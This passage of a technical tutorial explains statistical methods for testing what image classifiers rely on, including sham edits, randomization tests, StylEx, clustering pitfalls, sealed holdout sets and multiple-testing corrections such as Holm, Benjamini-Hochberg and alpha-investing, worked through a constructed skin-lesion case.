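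The user can test this by applying McNemar's test to the two edited copies. Far more photographs should be classified as benign after neutralising and malignant after the sham edit than the other way round. The interval for the difference should also lie above 10 points, the user's threshold for an effect that matters. Even then, the edit might have removed medical evidence, because dermatologists treat a blue-white veil over a lesion as a sign of melanoma. Neutralising only the skin around the lesion would help separate the effect of the veil from that of the lighting.

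Researchers already use sham edits, although not always under that name. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, describes passing an image through the generator without asking for a change. The classifier's scores hardly moved. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test for models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each picture. As a control, they told the same editor to preserve the picture's content. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than the sham edit did.

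That sham edit controls for the traces the editor usually leaves, but not for the loss of an object of a certain size. The researchers partly addressed this by also comparing the removal of objects relevant to the question with the removal of irrelevant ones. They rejected edits that changed more than 20% of the pixels or mostly fell outside the named object, which left 36% of the candidates from one collection and 41% from the other. Three annotators then judged 60 of the remaining pairs, and in 93% of their judgments the editor had removed the right object. Filters like these make the edits more trustworthy, but they limit the results to pictures that are easy to edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a similar filter that requires enough change inside the intended region and little outside it.

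### Replacing a feature at random

A single replacement might be an unlucky one. The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) of Burns and colleagues therefore uses many, and tests whether the original output is unusual among them. For a patch of one image, it works as follows:

1. Compute a test statistic t from the network's output, such as its score for "airship".
2. Replace the patch with a random draw from a model that predicts what could plausibly appear there, given the rest of the image. Compute the statistic again.
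3. Repeat this many times and calculate p as in a permutation test, by counting the replacements whose statistic is at least as large as t.
4. Do the same for the other patches and correct the p-values for multiple testing.

If 3 of 100 replacements score at least as high as the original, p = (3 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.04.

Burns and colleagues chose this null hypothesis because a test of conditional independence would count every feature as important. A network's output is a fixed function of its whole input, so changing any feature will alter the output in some decimal place. Their test instead requires the original output to be surprisingly high compared with the outputs from the replacements, so the result depends on which replacements are used. If nearly all photographs of a certain kind show a ruler, a faithful model will often replace one ruler with another, and the ruler will seem unimportant.

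Running an image generator thousands of times is slow, so they also introduced the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), which draws one replacement per patch and computes z, the original statistic minus the new one. If a patch doesn't matter, z is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many large positive ones to expect by chance. The test selects every patch with z at or above the lowest cutoff c for which

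(1 + number of patches with z ≤ −c) / (number of patches with z ≥ c) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings.

Suppose α = 0.2. At a cutoff of 0.5, six patches have differences of at least 0.5 and none has −0.5 or less, which gives 1/6 ≈ 0.17, so the test can select all six. At a cutoff of 0.3, nine patches have differences above 0.3 and one has a difference below −0.3, which gives 2/9 ≈ 0.22 and exceeds α. Because of the 1 in the formula, the test can't select fewer than five patches at this α, so it is no use for a single suspected feature in a single photograph.

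The OSFT's guarantee holds if the differences for the patches are independent. When a user pools several images, the proven limit rises to α times the largest number of patches tested in one image. The paper's main demonstration tested 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 images with α = 0.2. At least one image therefore had five or more patches, so the proven limit was at least 5 × 0.2 = 1, which rules nothing out. The IRT's guarantee holds under some forms of dependence between features but also assumes that its replacements come from the stated distribution.

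The better evidence of error control comes from simulations in which Burns and colleagues knew the important features. One model was a neural network trained to add up the sizes of 25 numbers. The other took 100 numbers in pairs and responded to a pair only if both numbers were large. With α = 0.2, the one-sided tests gave these results:

| Model and features | IRT: false findings | IRT: important features found | OSFT: false findings | OSFT: important features found |
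|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, independent | 14% | 98% | 21% | 96% |
| Network, correlated | 13% | 72% | 14% | 61% |
| Pairs, independent | 0.2% | 39% | 0.6% | 84% |
| Pairs, correlated | 0% | 0% | 7% | 2.5% |

False findings stayed near or below the 20% target. But for the paired model with correlated features, the tests found almost nothing, so a feature they don't select may still be important.

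In the demonstration on photographs, the OSFT selected 72 of the 222 patches as important to Inception v3, an image network. For one picture of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the network's probability from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it only to 0.811, but the test selected the sky too, because the inpainting program had filled it with something unrealistic. A person can catch this error by looking at the edited image, though a multiple-testing correction would miss it.

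The selections were also somewhat unstable. Burns and colleagues shifted each automatically drawn patch diagonally by one pixel and repeated the test. On average, a quarter of the patches selected in at least one of two runs were selected in only one of them. They also tested about 95,000 words and word fragments in 1,000 film reviews, using BERT to suggest replacements. The test selected about 4%, including "terrible" and "wonderful". Those selections are reassuring but weak evidence, since a method could select such words even if the classifier didn't rely on them.

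### Letting a generator find the features

In the tests so far, a person has to choose what to edit. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which searches for edits automatically. It uses a generator, a network that produces realistic images from lists of numbers. Changing one number in a list often changes one visible property of the image. An ordinary generator might leave out details that affect the classifier's output, such as small spots on a retina. StylEx therefore trains its generator to rebuild real images so that the classifier gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt image as for the original.

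The search then raises and lowers each number for many images and measures the average change in the classifier's output. It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images where that number changed the output substantially, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards numbers that change the output in the same direction whether they are raised or lowered.

For a classifier of retinal images, changing up to ten of these numbers flipped the label of every image tested, compared with none when the generator had been trained without the classifier. For images of sick and healthy leaves, it flipped 91% of labels when the generator had been trained with the classifier and 58% when it had not. For cat and dog pictures, ten changes flipped only 25% of labels, but 40 changes flipped 94%.

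Users could usually recognise what the edits changed. In one study, they saw two animations of the same edit, then chose which of two other animations matched. They were right between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. A separate group described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the edits they saw, their descriptions had a word in common. For example, everyone mentioned "glasses" for the top edit for a classifier of perceived age.

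The shared names are useful hypotheses, but the evidence for them is incomplete. People asked for the most prominent change have no reason to report smaller ones, such as wrinkles fading as the glasses disappear. The generator could also have learned to include patterns that people can't see but the classifier responds to. To check, a user could add or remove glasses with an unrelated editing program and compare the effect with that of a sham edit.

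### How a medical panel checked its hypotheses

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks using retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs, and chest X-rays. Medical specialists first described what each edit changed, and social scientists then added their interpretations. All the panel members, including machine learning engineers, reviewed the notes separately before meeting to discuss them.

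The panel checked many of its hypotheses against earlier research. For example, wider retinal veins raised the predicted probability of smoking, and previous studies had linked smoking to wider veins. Such matches show that the method can recover known signs, but this test is easy to pass because experts can find some support in the literature for many explanations. The panel noted several cases in which more than one hypothesis had support.

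Thicker eyeliner raised both the classifier's predicted probability of low haemoglobin and its predicted probability that the patient was female. Women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin, so the panel suspected that the network was using makeup as a clue to sex.

The most informative check involved corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris. A thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. Before learning the direction of the effect, medical experts had noted that the ring becomes more common with age, which would suggest worse control of diabetes. Colleagues who knew the dataset suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this explanation, but it was proposed after the result was known and still needs to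 be tested on other data.

Lang and colleagues left many of the other hypotheses to future studies. They also say their method was not designed to assess causality. They are right about disease, since eyeliner does not cause low haemoglobin. But the edits do show that something in the altered image changed the classifier's output, although the panel may not have identified it correctly.

Two details show why it helps to write hypotheses down precisely. According to the paper's results, overexposed, darker X-rays raised the predicted probability of an abnormality, but according to its abstract, underexposure did. The experts who chose which edits the panel would discuss also favoured changes that looked physiologically plausible, which could have excluded some of the artefacts that users most need to find.

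StylEx may also be a poor choice for the constructed case. Lang and colleagues warn that it can work poorly on clinical photographs of skin, where backgrounds, lighting and camera angles vary widely.

### Partners and substitutes

Removing a feature may change nothing because the network has a substitute for it. Suppose a network labels a photograph "kitchen" if it contains a cooker or a fridge. In a photograph with both, removing the cooker doesn't change the label because the fridge is enough. But removing both objects, or adding a cooker to an empty room, would show that the network does use cookers.

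Other features affect the output only when another feature is also present. If a network labels a photograph "wedding" only when it contains both a white dress and a bouquet, removing either will change the label, but adding a bouquet to a picture of an office will not. It is therefore useful to try both removal and insertion, since removal tends to miss features that have substitutes and insertion tends to miss features that depend on others.

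To measure how two features combine, the user needs four versions of each input: with both features, with each one alone, and with neither. If f is the network's score, the interaction is

[f(both) − f(second only)] − [f(first only) − f(neither)].

The interaction is the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. For the kitchen, with a score of 1 for "kitchen" and 0 otherwise, it is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. The negative value here means that one feature can replace the other. For the wedding, the interaction is +1.

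A null result can easily mislead, as an example from Burns and colleagues shows. Inception v3 gives the label "impala" a probability of 0.904 for a photograph of two impalas. Replacing the left animal lowers this only to 0.898, while replacing the right one lowers it to 0.307. LIME, a popular method for scoring parts of an input, had marked only the left animal as important. Burns and colleagues suggest that the network did not use that animal, but the remaining 0.307 might come from it. Replacing both animals would help test this.

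Weak features can also add up. In one example from *Explaining in Style*, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect on the classifier's output, but together they flipped the label. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so StylEx can add one change at a time, always choosing the one that changes the output most.

Photographs of skin lesions seem to contain many substitutes. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who covered every lesion with a black shape and trained a network on what was left. The network still distinguished malignant from benign cases with an AUC above 73%, about ten points lower than with the lesions visible. Covering the lesions with boxes instead, which also hid their outlines, made little difference. The surroundings evidently contain clues to the diagnosis, but a network trained on uncovered photographs might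 not use the same ones.

In the constructed case, the user can conclude that the ruler is not decisive in these photographs, because removing it while everything else stayed the same had almost no effect. The network might still respond to rulers when other clues are missing. If pen marks often appear beside the rulers, the user could remove both together and compare the result with a sham edit covering the same total area. The user could also insert rulers into photographs that have neither rulers nor pen marks.

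## Using fresh data and correcting for many hypotheses

The user in the constructed case formed the ruler hypothesis from 1,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000. Testing it on the original photographs would have given too small a p-value, because the calculation assumes that the user would have tested the same hypothesis whatever the data showed. But the user noticed rulers because many happened to be on the page, and a different page might have led them to test something else.

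### Groups that differ because a program sorted them

Clustering shows how large this error can be. A clustering program sorts inputs into groups with similar embeddings, and a user might then test whether two of the groups differ. Suppose the program receives 100 random numbers from a single bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It puts the 50 lowest in one group and the 50 highest in the other, so the group averages are about −0.8 and 0.8. The standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, which gives z = 1.6/0.2 = 8 and a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵, even though the sorting created the whole difference.

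*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this mistake by its common name, "double dipping", because the same data are used to form the groups and to test for differences between them. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated it on 2,000 artificial datasets, each with 100 points drawn from a single distribution. They used an algorithm to divide each dataset into three clusters. A standard test for a difference between two of the clusters gave p-values that were far too small. They point out that a popular program for analysing single cells has a function with the same flaw.

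Fresh data doesn't always fix this. If the user draws 100 new numbers and splits them at the same dividing line, the averages will again differ by about 1.6. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they formed clusters on one half of the data, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its nearest neighbours, and tested that second half. The test still compared the groups on the same quantity used to assign points to them.

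A user could make this mistake by using embeddings to assign the sealed photographs to clusters, then testing whether the clusters' embeddings differ. The user could instead test whether rulers are more common in one cluster than another, as long as the clustering rule comes from the exploration set and the raters don't know which cluster each photograph is in. The data for that test would come from the raters rather than from the embeddings used to form the clusters.

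### Adjusting the p-value for the search

Selective inference allows a valid test on the data that suggested the hypothesis. It compares the result only with other datasets that would have led to the same hypothesis. To test whether two clusters differ, Gao and colleagues ask how often the clusters' averages would be at least as far apart as observed among datasets that produce the same two clusters but have no true difference between them.

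Suppose a program finds two clusters of ten points in a plane. The points vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the cluster averages are 2.0 apart. If someone had chosen the groups in advance, the probability of a distance of at least t by chance would be

P(distance ≥ t) = exp(−t² / (2c²)), where c² = 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2.

For t = 2.0, this gives about 0.00005. But suppose the program would have returned these clusters only if their averages were at least 1.9 apart. The correct comparison is then with distances of 1.9 or more:

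p = exp(−2.0² / 0.4) / exp(−1.9² / 0.4) ≈ 0.38.

The distance between the two clusters' averages is unsurprising given that the algorithm found these clusters. To find the smallest distance at which it would still return them, Gao and colleagues mathematically push the clusters together or pull them apart, leaving everything else unchanged. In one of their examples, the averages were 4 apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more.

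Two papers extend the method to other questions. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) tests one measured quantity at a time, which for an embedding would be one of its numbers. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering to give a valid p-value each time two clusters merge.

Gao and colleagues hold more of the data fixed than the question requires, which simplifies the calculation but can reduce power. They also assume that the data are normally distributed, with independent measurements that all have the same variance. Embeddings often violate these assumptions because many of their numbers are correlated or exactly zero. A more basic obstacle for browsing is that selective inference requires knowing which other datasets would have led to the same hypothesis. Those datasets can be determined exactly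 for a clustering algorithm, but people who browse need fresh data because nobody can list every page of photographs that would have made a person think of rulers.

### What a sealed set requires and what it costs

A random split can leave almost the same example in both halves. Suppose a wildlife camera takes bursts of ten nearly identical pictures. If the user assigns each picture to a half at random, 99.8% of the bursts will have pictures in both halves. A coincidence in one burst, such as a fallen branch beside a deer, could then suggest a hypothesis in the exploration half and appear to confirm it in the other half.

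The remedy is to group the pictures first and assign whole groups at random. For medical photographs, a group should include all the photographs of one patient and any near-duplicates. The user can also keep entire clinics for the confirmation set. This is a harder test because it shows whether the finding holds where cameras and habits differ, but it needs several clinics in each set. With only one clinic in the confirmation set, the user can't tell a general failure from a peculiarity of that clinic.

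Setting data aside also reduces power. To detect a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ at the 0.05 level with 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

examples. For 30% against 25%, this is about 1,250 per group. The confirmation set in the constructed case has 200 photographs with a ruler and 800 without, so its power to detect this difference is only 29%. If all 2,000 photographs had been available for the test, with rulers equally common, the power would have been 51%. For the 10-point difference that the user cares about (35% against 25%), the power is 77% with the sealed half and would have been 97% with the whole collection.

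*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which splitting the data reduces statistical power from 0.99 to 0.76. Part of this loss comes from requiring significance in both halves, since each half has a power of 0.87 and 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76. A user who browses the first half and tests only on the second avoids that part of the loss, but still has to notice the pattern while browsing.

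A sealed set also stops being fresh data once the user has seen results from it. If the ruler test fails and the user thinks of a new hypothesis while looking through the sealed photographs, testing it on those same photographs would be circular again.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a reusable holdout for this situation. Zgraggen (2018) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, that it borrows techniques from differential privacy, the study of how to answer questions about a dataset without revealing any individual's record. The user never sees the sealed data. They submit a question to a program, which computes the answer on both the exploration set and the sealed set. If the two answers are close, the program returns the one from the exploration set, which reveals almost nothing new about the sealed data. Otherwise, it returns the sealed answer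 with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget.

If a difference is 20 points in the exploration set but only 3 in the sealed set, the program might return 4, and the user would learn that the pattern was mostly luck. If the sealed difference were 18, the program would return 20. The noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of any single photograph but small compared with the effects of interest, so the method works best with large collections. With only 1,000 sealed photographs, it is simpler to write down all the hypotheses first and open the set once.

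### Looking counts as comparing

Every page that the user browses and passes over is an unreported comparison. Suppose a page of neighbours has 40 properties that a person could name, and each has a 1% chance of appearing surprisingly often by luck. If the properties are independent, the chance that at least one stands out is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Over ten pages it is 98%. The user remembers a page where a property such as rulers stood out and forgets the others. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes comparisons within a view from comparisons between views.

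A large enough search can turn up absurd findings. For *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues surveyed people online and found that those who went to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. They warn that tools which automatically suggest charts or correlations make such findings more likely.

It is hard to say exactly which views count as tests. Zhao and colleagues propose default rules for people exploring a table with charts. A chart of the whole dataset, such as the numbers of men and women in a census, doesn't count unless the user had an expectation about it. A filtered chart, such as the same numbers among people earning over $50,000, counts as a test of whether the filter makes a difference. If the user puts charts of high and low earners side by side, a test of the difference between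 them replaces the earlier test. In their example, the user may have made four comparisons by the time she runs her first deliberate test. Four independent tests at the 0.05 level have an 18.5% chance of at least one false finding.

A page of neighbours resembles a filtered chart, because the user compares it with what the photographs usually look like. But the rule may count too much. *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, by Pu and Kay, describes Hullman and Heer's objection that people sometimes look at data only to become familiar with it. Zhao and colleagues let users mark a chart as merely descriptive, but would still count it if it influenced what the user looked at next, which is difficult for users to judge.

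A sealed set makes this dispute less important. Browsing the exploration set can't bias tests on the sealed set, so the user only needs to correct for the hypotheses tested there, including those that failed. Someone who tests hypotheses on the exploration set would have to count every comparison that could have led to a hypothesis.

Pu and Kay think multiple testing is part of a broader problem, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the garden of forking paths. Pu and Kay define it as "unaddressed flexibility in data analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions". Even a user who runs a single test may have chosen the layer, how to define a ruler and how to treat unclear cases after seeing the data. Each choice may be reasonable, but different data would have led to different choices.

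When the aim is to estimate an effect, Pu and Kay suggest regularization, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a cautious value such as zero. Suppose a feature appears to raise the malignant rate by 20 points, with a standard error of 10. If the true effects of such features average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the adjusted estimate is

20 × 5² / (5² + 10²) = 4 points.

The adjustment would change an estimate with a small standard error much less. But it depends on a good guess about the typical size of effects, which a user with few earlier results will not have. Pu and Kay's position paper doesn't test whether such adjustments help people reach better conclusions.

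### How often discoveries are false

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people's discoveries are wrong. The researchers asked 28 university students to explore artificial data about shoppers or sleepers and report "any reliable observations". All had taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data analysis. Each student had up to 15 minutes with a different dataset of 300 or 1,000 records, and could create and filter charts by dragging items on a screen.

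The researchers had generated the data, so they could tell that over 60% of the observations were false. According to Zgraggen's thesis, which describes the study in more detail, participants made an average of 5.5 observations each, of which 3.25 claimed a relationship or other pattern that didn't exist and one correctly claimed a pattern. The average false discovery rate was 74%. When participants said there was no relationship, however, they were nearly always right.

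The figures partly reflect how rare true relationships were. Each dataset had 10 or 12 attributes grouped into pairs, and only attributes in the same pair were truly correlated, so about nine in ten possible pairings were unrelated. The same students might have had a much lower false discovery rate in data with more real patterns. Someone browsing photographs probably faces similar odds, since most of the properties that neighbours share have nothing to do with the network's decision.

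Zgraggen and colleagues compared two remedies. The first tested each observation on a new dataset from the same source, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction (explained below). The second used the original data but corrected for every comparison the participant had made, including those they had passed over. The results were similar, and Pu and Kay report that counting all the comparisons brought the false discovery rate roughly to its intended level. But to count them, an experimenter had to watch a recording of each session with the participant, pause at every interaction, and use eye-tracking data to help the participant recall what they had been comparing. A sealed set is therefore far more practical for someone working alone.

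The students had no financial reason to be careful, but the participants in *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) did. The study tested whether people corrected for multiple comparisons and whether displaying uncertainty improved their decisions. Online, 180 people acted as business analysts and decided which sales regions were profitable. Each person saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at once, one per region, and each graph was based on 20 of the region's 200 stores. About 70% of the regions were not profitable.

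Sarma and colleagues intended their payoffs to encourage a false discovery rate of 25% or less. Participants won 50 points for correctly marking a region profitable and lost 150 for doing so wrongly. They won 10 points for correctly rejecting a region and lost 40 for missing a profitable one. These payoffs match the 25% target only approximately, because someone maximising points should mark any region with at least a 64% chance of being profitable, which could give a rate above or below 25% depending on the data. Everyone faced the same payoffs, so the study can't show whether the penalties themselves reduced false discoveries.

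The table compares participants with two automatic strategies, one of which tested every graph at the 0.25 level without correction. The other used Benjamini-Hochberg:

| Who decided, and from which display | False positives as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|
| People who saw the raw data points | More than the uncorrected strategy |
| People who saw averages with 50% confidence intervals | 14–15% |
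| People who saw a curve of the plausible averages | 10–13% |
| Uncorrected strategy | About 19–22% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | About 1–4% |

Displaying the uncertainty helped, but the average false discovery rate was above 25% with every display. Sarma and colleagues suggest that participants who saw confidence intervals or curves may have partly corrected for multiple comparisons. General caution would explain the result equally well, because participants didn't become stricter when the number of graphs rose from 12 to 20, as a real correction would require. Either way, it makes sense to leave the correction to a formula.

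### Three ways to correct ten tests

After testing the ruler and the blue-white tint, the user in the constructed case edits eight other suspected features that they had listed while browsing, such as hair and pen marks. The ten p-values, in order, are 0.0002 (the tint), 0.004, 0.011, 0.019, 0.030, 0.040, 0.21, 0.38, 0.62 and 1.00 (the ruler). Six are below 0.05. But if none of ten features had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

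1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m. A test passes if p ≤ α/m, which here is 0.05/10 = 0.005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding across all tests, at or below 5%.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. The user sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that test and all later ones count as not significant.

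The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The user sorts the p-values in the same way and finds the largest rank k for which

pₖ ≤ (k/m) × α.

The tests ranked 1 to k then pass, even if one of them was above its own limit.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
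| 3 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Two features pass both Bonferroni and Holm, and four pass Benjamini-Hochberg. If the third p-value had been 0.006, for example, more features would have passed Holm than Bonferroni.

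Benjamini-Hochberg does not guarantee that at most 5% of these four findings are false. With four findings, the false share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. What the procedure bounds is an expected proportion: over many repetitions of the whole study, the average false share would be at most 5%, counting a study with no findings as 0%. (A local false discovery rate, which Janik and Sankaran use for concept directions, instead estimates the chance that one particular finding is false.)

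The choice between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg depends on what the user will do with the results. If the findings will lead clinics to change how they take photographs, even one false finding could lead to an expensive, needless change, which favours Holm. If the user only wants a shortlist for further study, Benjamini-Hochberg usually misses fewer real effects.

All three procedures depend on counting every test. If the user left out the three tests with the largest p-values, the sixth Benjamini-Hochberg limit would rise to (6/7) × 0.05 ≈ 0.043, and the six smallest p-values would all pass. The user therefore recorded every idea, including the ones that failed.

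The tests may also be dependent, since they use overlapping sets of photographs. Bonferroni and Holm work under any kind of dependence. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version covers any dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests this sum is about 2.93, and only the tint would pass.

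Users rarely report every finding with equal emphasis. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a procedure controls the false discovery rate for a set of independent tests, it also controls the rate for any subset of the findings that the user chooses without regard to the p-values. The choice must also be unrelated to which findings are true, which is harder to ensure. Surprising findings are more likely to be false, so if a user highlights them, a larger share of the highlighted findings will probably be false.

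### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

If the user tests an eleventh feature and gets p = 0.5, the fourth Benjamini-Hochberg limit falls from 0.020 to (4/11) × 0.05 ≈ 0.018. The feature with p = 0.019 then no longer passes, though its data haven't changed. This is a problem if the user has already reported it. A simple alternative is to halve the limit with each test: 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. Later tests then can't change earlier results, but by the tenth test the limit is about 0.00005.

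Alpha-investing avoids both problems by treating the permitted error as a budget. Each test puts part of the budget at risk, a failed test loses that part, and a finding earns more. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the method, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it for people exploring data. One of their rules always keeps a fixed fraction β of the budget after a failure. If W is the current budget, the limit for the next test is

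αⱼ = W(1 − β) / (1 + W(1 − β)), or 0.05 if that is smaller.

If p is below the limit, the budget rises by 0.05. Otherwise, it falls by αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ), leaving a budget of βW unless the limit was capped at 0.05.

The budget starts at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Here is a short run with β = 0.5 and five of the p-values from the constructed case:

| Test | p-value | Limit | Result | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
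| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.0232 | Fails | 0.0238 |
| Tint | 0.0002 | 0.0117 | Passes | 0.0738 |
| Third feature | 0.21 | 0.0356 | Fails | 0.0369 |
| Fourth feature | 0.019 | 0.0181 | Fails | 0.0184 |
| Fifth feature | 0.004 | 0.0091 | Passes | 0.0684 |

The fourth feature narrowly fails. If the user had tested it before the third, its limit would have been 0.0356 and it would have passed. Because the order matters, it makes sense to test the most promising hypotheses first. The user must not choose the order by looking at the p-values.

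With this rule, the budget never reaches zero, but five failures at the start would lower the limit for the sixth test to about 0.0007. Another of Zhao and colleagues' rules subtracts the same amount from the budget for each failure. If that amount is a tenth of the initial budget, the user has to stop after ten failures and no findings. Other rules set a higher limit after a finding, or a lower one for hypotheses that rest on few records.

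Alpha-investing controls a variant called the marginal false discovery rate. If V is the number of false findings and R the number of all findings, it guarantees that

E[V] / (E[R] + 0.95) ≤ 0.05,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. This is a ratio of two averages, whereas the ordinary false discovery rate is the average of a ratio.

The guarantee requires each test to keep its stated error rate whatever the earlier results were. Zhao and colleagues assume that the tests are independent, which ensures this. Using the results of one test on the sealed photographs to form the next hypothesis would violate this requirement, so new hypotheses should still come from the exploration set or new data.

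### From groups to single units

A network layer can have hundreds of units, and a correction for testing each one separately leaves little power. Many of the units also respond to nearly the same thing. If a test asks whether one of them adds information beyond the rest, its near-copy will make the answer look like "no". *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a method that starts with large groups of units and works down to smaller ones:

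1. On one sample of inputs, arrange the units of a layer in a tree. Strongly correlated units join first, and the whole layer is at the top.
2. On a separate sample, test whether the whole layer carries information about the target, which is the measured quantity that the network learned to predict.
3. If it does, test the two groups below it, asking whether each one carries information beyond the rest of the layer. Continue downwards only from groups that pass.
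4. Use a limit of α × (units in the group) / (units in the layer).

For a layer of eight units and α = 0.05, the limits are 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.025 for a group of four, 0.0125 for a pair and 0.00625 for a single unit.

These limits keep the chance of any false finding over the whole tree to at most 5%. The method reaches a group only through the larger groups that contain it, so the first false finding on any path must be the largest uninformative group on that path. These largest uninformative groups never overlap, so their sizes add up to at most the size of the layer, and their limits add up to at most 0.05. The argument requires a valid p-value for each group and a tree that doesn't depend on the test sample.

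The test predicts both the target and the group's scores from the remaining units, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The scores can be activations or relevance scores, which trace the network's output back to each unit. A result based on activations can reveal information that the network has but doesn't use, while one based on relevance scores concerns units that contribute to the output.

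In simulations, the researchers placed short patterns in random DNA sequences and built a layer with 32 units, each detecting one pattern. Some units detected patterns that affected the target, and others were shortcuts, which the network used although their patterns had no effect on the target. The method kept the chance of a false finding close to 5% in every scenario. With 2,000 or more sequences in the basic scenario, it found nearly all the informative units and groups. Choosing the units with the highest average scores nearly always included at least one wrong unit and found only about half of the right ones.

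The advantage of testing groups was clearest when pairs of units detected patterns that usually occurred together. CUTTIE identified a group within almost every such pair even with 200 sequences, half of them used to build the tree. Testing units separately, while accounting for the rest of the layer, required at least 2,000 sequences. But the tree doesn't make it easier to identify a single unit, because the limit at the bottom of the tree is the same as Bonferroni's.

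The researchers also applied the method to a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 types of cell. The method selected 112 of 352 units, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5% across the five layers. Many of the patterns these units detected matched known binding sites of proteins that regulate genes in the corresponding cells. This agreement is encouraging because the network had received no information about those sites. However, the error guarantee covers only the choice of units, not the names for their patterns. It also may not extend to more typical DNA, because the test sequences had especially large differences between cell types.

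A selected unit's pattern doesn't necessarily drive the target either. In one simulation, relevance scores led the method to select shortcut units because their patterns often occurred with patterns that did affect the target. The paper notes that such a result correctly shows that the units carry information about the target, but not that their patterns drive it.

The same arrangement could help with edits to photographs. In the constructed case, the user could plan a tree of edits in which the top edit removes all ten suspected features, a lower one removes only the four kinds of object beside the lesion, and the lowest ones remove a single feature each. The limits at these three levels would be 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005. The larger edits could reveal features that substitute for one another, such as a coin and a pen mark, which single edits tend to miss.

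## Checking the procedure where the answer is known

In the constructed case, the first association test gave a highly significant result for rulers, but this result was not decisive. The null hypothesis was that rulers and the network's label are unrelated, which was false simply because doctors tend to measure worrying lesions.

*Null importance* (2026) similarly points out that, for methods that score features, the meaning of "irrelevant" depends on the question. A feature may be irrelevant to prediction if predictions are no worse without it, but it is irrelevant to a question about causes only if changing it has no effect.

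The user can check for a badly chosen null hypothesis, which fresh data and corrections for multiple testing don't reveal, by running the whole procedure, browsing included, on networks where the answer is already known. If a network has learned nothing, the user should find no explanations of what it has learned. The user should also be able to find a decisive feature that was planted in a network.

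### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

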